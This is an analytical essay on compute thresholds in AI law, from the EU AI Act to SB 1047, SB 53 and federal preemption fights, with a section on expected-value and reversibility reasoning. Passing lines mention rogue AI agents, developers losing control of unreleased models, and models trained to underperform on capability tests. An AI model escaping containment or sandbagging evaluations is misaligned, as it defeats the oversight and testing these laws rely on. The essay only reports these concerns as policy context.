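Many of the people who warned the public about AI also wanted laws, and a law on dangerous AI has to specify which models it covers. Since 2023 lawmakers have often used a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has legal duties. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶.

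*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, a single chip would take about 1,000 years to reach the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler favor training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, which lets regulators use it early. According to the scaling laws, more compute produces more capable models, which can do more damage if they fail or if someone misuses them. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high enough threshold also spares small developers.

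That last advantage shrinks over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, cites estimates that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and that computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.35 each year. After five years at that rate, reaching the EU threshold would cost about $1.6 million.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

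training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is nearly four times the EU threshold. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation needed to process long texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the simple formula is only about 6% too low.

Regulators can check such a figure by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Erben and colleagues say that training usually achieves 20 to 60% of top speed. At 40%, training would have taken about 67 days, which is plausible because large runs usually take two to four months.

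DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Only those 37 billion count, because the others do no arithmetic while they sit idle. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is therefore about a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly counting all its parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

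### Capable models below the line

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published a critique of compute thresholds. As Erben and colleagues summarize it, she argued that compute was becoming a less reliable guide to capability, since smaller models often beat larger ones. She also argued that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date, that the laws didn't explain how to count compute in newer kinds of model, and that nobody had given a clear scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

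Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), published the same month, similarly argued that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Cohere sells language models, so it had an interest in lighter rules, but we can still check its predictions.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If efficiency gains cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could match GPT-4 two years later with 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

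Something like this happened in January 2025, within months of Hooker's critique, when DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason through problems. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was about as good at mathematics and programming as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

The extra training almost certainly didn't take R1 over the 10²⁵ threshold, because it would have needed about twice as much compute as V3's original training. Heim and Koessler found that such later training usually added around 1% to the original compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Even ten times that 14% would have left R1 below the threshold. The prediction that efficient, capable models would fall below it therefore held up.

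Hooker's broader claim about compute and capability held up less well. Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their scores on standard tests. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, a modest error given that the largest model named in the study had used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. The biggest miss among the named models was DeepSeek-V2, which scored like a model with 4.6 times its compute. So compute was still a reasonable guide to capability for most models, but a poor one for a developer as efficient as DeepSeek.

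### Reasoning at the time of use

A model can also give better answers by using more compute on each question. If a user has a model attempt a problem 100 times and keeps the best attempt, answering takes about 100 times as much compute, but the model's training compute stays the same. Critics expected that thresholds based on training compute would not account for this kind of improvement.

They were right about how compute is counted. The AI Act counts the compute used to improve a model before its release, which includes teaching it to reason but not the reasoning it later does for customers. The omission could be large, since Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements made after the main training run were worth up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained on 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU threshold.

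The largest reasoning models still seem to be above the threshold. Epoch AI thinks o1 and its successor o3 are, because OpenAI probably built them on already large models, though it calls these judgements speculative. The smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below it. The prediction has held up, but so far it matters mainly for smaller models and for efficient ones such as R1.

Erben and colleagues reply that the extra computing happens downstream, after the developer has finished, so a threshold aimed at developers shouldn't cover it. That may be a sensible way to divide legal duties, but it leaves part of the risk uncounted. They also warn that thresholds would stop working altogether if developers could keep improving old models with little extra training compute. They saw no sign of this and pointed to the continued growth in training compute. But that growth only shows that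 developers still find larger training runs worthwhile. It doesn't rule out danger from a model improved with little extra compute, and R1 was an early sign of the trend they feared.

### How many models the line covers

Critics also predicted that a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that threshold.

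Two forecasts from 2025 suggest how fast the number of models above compute thresholds might grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected how much compute the world would spend on training and how developers would divide it between large and small models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) extrapolated investment and the number of notable models released each year.

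| | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's forecast for the start of 2027 | No forecast | About 30 (10 to 80 in its other scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 | 103 to 306, with a median of 165 | 45 to 148, with a median of 81 |
| Epoch AI's forecast for the start of 2030 | No forecast | Over 200 |

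The 2025 counts are rough because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that were probably below 10²⁵ but couldn't be ruled out. It also labeled ten of the 33 as speculative, and it says speculative figures in its database can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. One of the two models above 10²⁶ is Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI thought had probably used between half and twice that amount. The other, xAI's Grok-3, was clearly above it, at 4.6 × 10²⁶.

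Developers know their own figures much better, but close cases could still cause disputes. Nine of the 33 models had estimates below twice the EU threshold, and the two ways of counting compute can differ by up to a factor of two.

These numbers also differ from the number of models that the AI Act covers. Kumar and Manning point out that a model available only in China would be exempt, that video generators might not count as general-purpose AI, and that the rules might not apply to models already on the market in August 2025. But companies that modify someone else's model might also have duties, which would raise the number.

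Even so, the critics were right that a fixed threshold would cover more models over time, many of them no longer exceptional. GPT-4 used less than a twentieth of Grok-3's compute. The AI Act reserves its extra duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A 2023 model can be above 10²⁵ and still fall far short of that standard in 2025.

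It's too early to judge the forecasts themselves. Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP for January 2027, and a new count then by the same method would show whether it was right.

### Two kinds of mistake

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model, which puts the public at risk, or cover a harmless one, which burdens mainly the developer but also the regulator that has to read its reports. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but also many models that nobody worries about.

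Being capable doesn't make R1 dangerous, and there is no well-documented case of a model below the threshold causing the kind of large-scale harm that the AI Act is meant to prevent. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, may be a dangerous model that the threshold misses. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in October 2026 it led the downloadable models in hacking ability and was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. It would be a much more worrying example than R1 if its training compute is below 10²⁵.

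Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is meant only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler agree that it is a crude measure of risk. They think it should determine which models regulators hear about and which ones developers must test, and that the test results should then determine what precautions a developer has to take. On this view, including a harmless model does little harm, because testing will clear it.

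Using compute only as a first filter, with further testing to follow, is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models but a weak answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. A dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second round of testing. If compute is only a filter, that is a reason to set the threshold low and accept more false alarms.

The usual objection to a low threshold, that regulators have limited time, is weaker if they examine the largest models first. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous. A low threshold covers 60 models, including all five dangerous ones, and a high threshold covers 15, including four. If the regulator can examine only 15 models and picks them at random, it will find on average 1.25 dangerous models with the low threshold and four with the high one. If it starts with the largest models instead, it will find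 the same four with either threshold, and the low one also lets it examine a smaller model that gives it a particular reason to worry. The main burden of the low threshold then falls on the developers of the 45 additional models it covers, who have to test them and write reports.

### Whether the laws use compute as a filter

The US order used compute largely as Heim and Koessler recommend, to determine which developers had to report to the government but not which models they could release. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

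The AI Act goes further and requires the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Some of these duties are precautions that apply before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute if they can be lifted later. Under the Act, a developer can try to get them lifted by showing that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

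The Act also lets the European Commission designate dangerous models below the compute threshold on other grounds. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Erben and colleagues argue, in answer to Hooker, that the EU therefore doesn't need to lower the threshold to catch small but dangerous models, because it can designate them one at a time.

That answer depends on the Commission using its power to designate models below the compute threshold. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal document gave low priority to the criteria for designating such models. The Commission also has few people to do the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026) when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2,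 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Act treats compute as a first filter, but in practice a model below the threshold may get little attention.

### The dispute over raising the EU line

Almost everyone involved agrees that the EU should be ready to change its threshold, but there are good reasons to move it either way. As training becomes more efficient, the EU would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability. Heim and Koessler also see reason to raise it if regulators learn that models just above it are fairly safe, if society gets better at coping with those models, or if cheaper computing pushes the models of developers with fewer resources above the threshold.

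Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI could name only two models above 10²⁶, and one of those was doubtful. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below the proposed threshold. So a threshold of 10²⁶ would probably have covered too few models at first, and by Epoch AI's forecast it will soon cover too many.

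A threshold that moves with the largest training run would avoid this problem. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. After Grok-3, it would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But one company's huge training run could change the duties of all the other developers, making it hard for them to plan. Companies might also time their announcements to move the threshold. As the largest runs grew, an efficient developer such as DeepSeek would fall even further below it.

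Regulators could instead use test scores, which measure capability directly. A companion study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* suggests combining scores from many tests into a single measure. This would help with efficient models and reasoning models, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer could deliberately train a model to score badly. Scores are therefore better as a second check than as a replacement for compute.

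Political pressure in Europe has mostly been for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. On Epoch AI's estimates, a higher threshold would have exempted both models above 10²⁵ from the French company Mistral. But people can favor a higher threshold for other reasons. Experts including Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, also supported revising it, along with giving developers a way to challenge their classification.

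The Commission can change the threshold without waiting for a new law. It planned to brief member states in September 2025, but the following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it still hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the coming months. The fixed threshold had therefore gone out of date, as Hooker warned it would, before the EU could enforce the rules that depended on it.

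Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would reduce the number of harmless models that the AI Act covers, but it would also make the Act more likely to miss dangerous ones. A model like DeepSeek-V3, now at a third of the threshold, would be at a thirtieth of the new one. Developers could train models with ten times as much compute as the current limit before the threshold applied.

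## The political effects of campaigning for compute thresholds

A law that measures the wrong thing can still do good if it makes companies publish their safety plans or leads to a better law, while the fight over even a well-designed bill can do harm by turning politicians against the whole subject. In the United States, campaigners for compute thresholds got an executive order, then lost their most ambitious state bill, and then saw three states enact milder laws.

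### An order that lasted less than 15 months

President Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023. Congress had passed no law on AI safety, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Some companies were then asking for more regulation than he ordered. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models.

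An executive order needs no votes in Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and President Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but never finished it. But California and New York later put the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations into their own laws.

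### SB 1047 and the veto

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

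OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Much of the public criticism was about the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes objections that it would go out of date and miss efficient models. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes very similar objections.

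The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading (veto message, quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶, so the threshold was probably not his main objection in 2024. The parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 leaves out are a better guide to why SB 1047 was so hard to pass.

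### What the later laws kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it, as IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts. The amended law closely follows California's.

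| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Additional test of size | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Same as California |
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
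| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds only small differences in which models the two laws cover. New York's law requires some connection to the state and exempts universities doing academic research.

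Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. All three states rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, so this approach has supporters beyond the original campaign.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions. Its main benefit is supposed to be information, since published plans and incident reports give lawmakers evidence for the next law. SB 1047 would have required developers to act on such evidence immediately and allowed the state to sue them if they judged the risk badly.

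### Scoring the predictions about SB 1047

Because SB 1047 never took effect, nobody can observe most of the consequences that people predicted.

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bill will harm startups | It never took effect | Cannot be told |
| It will discourage companies from publishing open models | It never took effect | Cannot be told |
| Developers will leave California | It never took effect, and the leading labs stayed after SB 53 | Cannot be told |
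| It will make developers safer at little cost | It never took effect | Cannot be told |
| The campaign will cause a backlash | Opponents tried to override state laws and spent heavily on elections | Held up as a forecast; the campaign's share of the blame cannot be told |
| The backlash will close the way to later laws | Three states passed laws, and members of Congress proposed stronger ones | Failed |

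Few startups could have spent $100 million training one model, so the bill would rarely have affected them directly. But startups often build on models that larger companies publish for anyone to download, and the more serious worry was that a company such as Meta might stop publishing them if it could be liable for what others did with them. Wiener reduced this risk by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled, but he didn't remove the liability.

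OpenAI warned in August 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco under SB 53, but this is a weak test of the claim because SB 53 requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have. A better test would be a state that required audits and imposed liability while its neighbors did not.

The supporters' prediction is equally hard to judge from SB 53. In September 2026 a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate in a letter that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Some of the signatories had sponsored SB 1047. If the coalition is right, SB 53 hasn't produced full transparency, which was its own aim, but that doesn't show whether audits would have worked better.

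### The backlash and the fight over preemption

The backlash mostly took the form of preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in Congress | Would have blocked them, along with most other state AI laws |
| December 2025 | Executive order by President Trump | Told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court |
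| March 2026 | White House framework for Congress | States should not regulate AI development |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Would have overridden them for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | Would have overridden them |
| September 2026 | Draft by Senate negotiators | Would have overridden them |
| October 2026 | Draft circulated by Anthropic | Would have overridden them |
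| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | Would leave stronger state laws in force |

The moratorium was the most dangerous of these for the campaign, because it offered no federal safety rules in return. The House passed it as part of a budget bill. A Senate committee then tied it to federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported, so that states would lose funding if they regulated AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If it had passed, SB 53 could hardly have followed three months later, and the critics who feared a backlash would have been right.

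SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. But the threat of preemption didn't stop other states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, though pressure from Washington and the industry may have made her more eager to weaken it.

Some of the backlash was financial. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million to help candidates who favored light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a forecast that AI money in the 2028 election will far exceed what the industry spent on the midterms.

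It is unclear how much SB 1047 contributed to this. Companies would have opposed costly rules anyway, and by 2025 state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring. The White House also had a broader reason for its position, since it regarded AI development as interstate by nature and important to national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. We might learn whether Leading the Future's founders were reacting to SB 1047 in particular if anyone published the group's planning documents from before its launch.

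Preemption can also make a good bill harmful. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for AI safety so far but judged it net-negative as written, because it would override so many state laws. Suppose a federal law is worth 5 points on some scale of safety and replaces state laws worth 3. Passing it gains 2 points today, but if the states would have strengthened their laws to 7 points within the three years, safety ends up 2 points lower than it would have been without the federal law. Whether Bullock is right therefore depends partly on what the states would have done, which supporters of the draft could reasonably dispute.

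Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had narrowed the FRONTIER Act's preemption of state law by the time they introduced the bill in July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said they still wanted a single national standard to avoid differing state rules. In September, Senate negotiators combined preemption with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

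The draft bill that leaked in October, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, shows that preemption had support beyond opponents of regulation. It would have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

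### The three federal bills

Two months later, none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The three bills also revive much of what California dropped. The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts rely on independent organizations to check developers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, a power SB 1047 never included. The White House has also acted without waiting for Congress, giving leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

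None of these bills is law. Only SAFE has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Congress has also been slow with milder proposals. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Congress was debating stronger laws only 26 months after the veto, which would not have happened if a backlash had ruled out later legislation.

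The campaign doesn't deserve most of the credit for this change. Bullock dates the shift in Washington to the announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes a congressman asking for new rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, cited expert warnings and rogue AI agents as his reasons for legislating in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

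The campaign had more influence on what the bills contain. When alarmed members of Congress looked for something to propose, California had already tried safety plans and incident reports. Compute thresholds had also reached Congress before Mythos. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal tests for developers whose systems crossed a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A year later, amid what Solender (2026) called an "AI panic", the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote.

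### Was the FLOP standard a distraction?

In June 2026 three people who have worked at OpenAI disagreed in public posts about the FLOP standard. Joshua Achiam called it a costly distraction, while Yo Shavit defended it as protection for smaller models. Adrien Ecoffet asked for a blameless review, an engineering practice in which people work out what went wrong without punishing anyone, so nobody has a reason to hide mistakes.

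Achiam's view has some support. The threshold gave critics an easy target and gave Newsom a respectable reason for his veto. Campaigners also spent time defending a number that was bound to go out of date. But Newsom signed SB 53, which also used a compute threshold, and this suggests the number was not the main obstacle. The dispute over liability and audits would probably have been just as bitter if SB 1047 had used some other measure.

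Shavit's defense is stronger, because a law on advanced AI needs some way to exempt students and small companies. Compute isn't the only way to do this, since SB 53 also uses revenue. A revenue test is easy to check and doesn't start to cover small companies as chips get cheaper, but it would exempt a small company that trains a very capable model.

Ecoffet's review could settle part of this. Reviewers could count how many of the objections in companies' letters about SB 1047 would have disappeared under a different threshold. If most would have, Achiam is right about the political harm. Using the original letters would also protect the reviewers from hindsight, since by 2026 everyone knew how the bill had ended.

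The venture capitalist David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, made nearly the opposite complaint to Shavit's that October. The Anthropic draft set its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

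Sacks was hardly neutral, since he invests in technology companies and had accused Anthropic a year earlier of using fear to win rules that suited it. But his argument about cost is sound. If 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, as Erben and colleagues reported, then 10²⁶ cost about $70 million. Many startups can raise $7 million, but few can spend $70 million on one model, and both costs are falling.

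There is also a good reason for the lower threshold, since a law with the states' threshold could miss many models from one of the world's leading developers. In December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 10²⁶ operations (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Combining 10²⁵ with a revenue test like California's would cover those models while sparing the startups Sacks was worried about.

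### Power that governments keep

Jack Clark raised a different objection in his 2024 look back at GPT-2, warning that proposals built around severe risks tend to give a regulator a great deal of power, and that governments rarely give power back. If he is right, a mistaken law will be hard to undo, and campaigners should ask for less than their fears suggest.

So far, the record on compute thresholds offers little support for Clark's warning. The federal government gave up the power to demand reports in January 2025, as soon as a president who disliked it took office. But this is only one case, and an executive order is easier to cancel than a law. The EU has been slow to change its threshold, which fits the warning better.

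The government has since taken much more power than SB 1047 would have given California, without a new law. It used export controls to force the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026. By October it was running what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system, under an unpublished framework, and outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Even a crude published threshold would have let developers know whether they needed permission. Clark's warning may therefore apply more to emergency powers that officials claim during a crisis than to narrow laws that legislators debate beforehand.

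### Did the campaign help or delay regulation?

The campaign for SB 1047 probably brought state regulation forward. Without the campaign, Newsom would have had no bill to veto and less reason to convene the experts whose advice led to SB 53. New York and Illinois would then have had no California law to copy. Alarm over Mythos might still have produced similar laws in late 2026 or 2027.

Campaigners could have asked only for transparency in 2024. A transparency bill passed that year might have taken effect in January 2025, a year before SB 53 did, so a year is a reasonable upper limit on how much the more ambitious SB 1047 delayed regulation in California. The loss was probably small, since the leading companies were already publishing safety policies voluntarily. There may even have been no loss, because SB 53 seemed moderate to many people only after the fight over SB 1047.

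On balance, the campaign seems to have done more to get AI laws passed than to delay them. It is too early to tell whether those laws have made AI safer, because the oldest has been in force for less than a year. The assessment of the campaign would change if Congress replaced the state laws with something weaker. That is less likely with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January 2027, but the Senate negotiators and Anthropic were both proposing preemption only weeks before the midterms.

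## Choosing by expected value, information and reversibility

People who founded labs, withheld models or lobbied for SB 1047 had to decide before they could know whether they would help. The standard way to make such a decision is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the *expected value*. Suppose an action has a 55% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 45% chance of doing 10 points of harm, while doing nothing is worth zero. The expected value of acting is

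0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = +1

So acting looks barely right, and it would be wrong if the true chance of doing good were 49%. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nobody can estimate AI risks well enough for this kind of calculation, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. It adds that the effects of policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

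That is a good reason to distrust the +1. But refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the decision, since anyone who goes ahead when the possible benefit and harm are equally large is acting as if the chance of doing good were above 50%. Rough numbers can also show whether it's worth finding out more before acting.

### What it is worth to know the sign

Suppose the decision-maker could learn for certain whether the action would help before taking it. They would act if it would help and do nothing if it wouldn't:

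0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 0 = 5.5

The knowledge raises the expected result from 1 point to 5.5, so the *value of information* here is up to 4.5 points, far more than the value of the action itself.

But learning usually takes time, and the evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose that waiting a year reduces both the possible good and the possible harm from 10 points to 8. The table compares the expected value of acting now with that of waiting, under two kinds of evidence.

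| Chance that the action helps | Act now | Wait for a certain answer | Wait for evidence that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Waiting for a certain answer is better than acting now if the chance that the action helps is below about 83%. With the weaker evidence, that threshold falls to about 63%. In the bottom row, a discouraging result from the weaker evidence would lower the chance only from 90% to 79%. The decision-maker would still go ahead, so the year of waiting would be wasted.

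In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) makes the same point without the arithmetic. Delaying an action is better only if people will know more later or the action will do more good then. Delay can also mean missing the only chance to act, such as a vote on a bill.

OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 but learned little before other people published a copy. Its founders would probably have learned even less from a year of study before starting OpenAI, because nobody could have observed in 2015 whether a non-profit board could control a company that didn't exist yet.

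### Keeping the option to reverse

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop natural land when its future value is uncertain. Because clearing a forest can't be undone, keeping it for now leaves both choices open.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with invented numbers. Keeping the forest forever is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. Someone who waits to find out therefore gets 320 or 140, rather than risking 60. An ordinary cost-benefit study compares clearing the forest today with keeping it forever, so it leaves out this advantage of waiting.

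Irreversibility makes an action less attractive, but the benefits may still be large enough to justify it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) proposes measuring a decision's reversibility by the resources directly needed to undo it. But the option to go back is worthless if nobody will ever learn whether the decision was a mistake.

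When people can learn whether an action is working, being able to reverse it may justify trying it even if it will probably do harm. Suppose an action has a 45% chance of doing 10 points of good each year and a 55% chance of doing 10 points of harm. Its expected value in the first year is −1. If everyone can see by the end of that year whether it is working, they can continue it only if it is. The second year is then worth 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and the two years together are worth 3.5. If nobody can stop it, the second year is also worth −1, and the total is −2.

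Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses this reasoning against calls to delay AI. If a technology's harms show up only through use, and people can stop using it, adopting it sooner can be best even for a moderate pessimist. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt such technologies gradually. Gans traces the disagreement to their assumption that people learn about the risks as time passes, however little they use the technology.

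Sometimes people have to act to learn what they need to know, and sometimes they can learn it first. Fisher and Hanemann point out that an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is, but biologists can study the medicinal value of plants without anyone clearing the forest. Anthropic could test Claude Mythos's hacking abilities before releasing it. OpenAI would have found it much harder to learn how Google would react to ChatGPT without launching it, and after the launch it couldn't undo the reaction.

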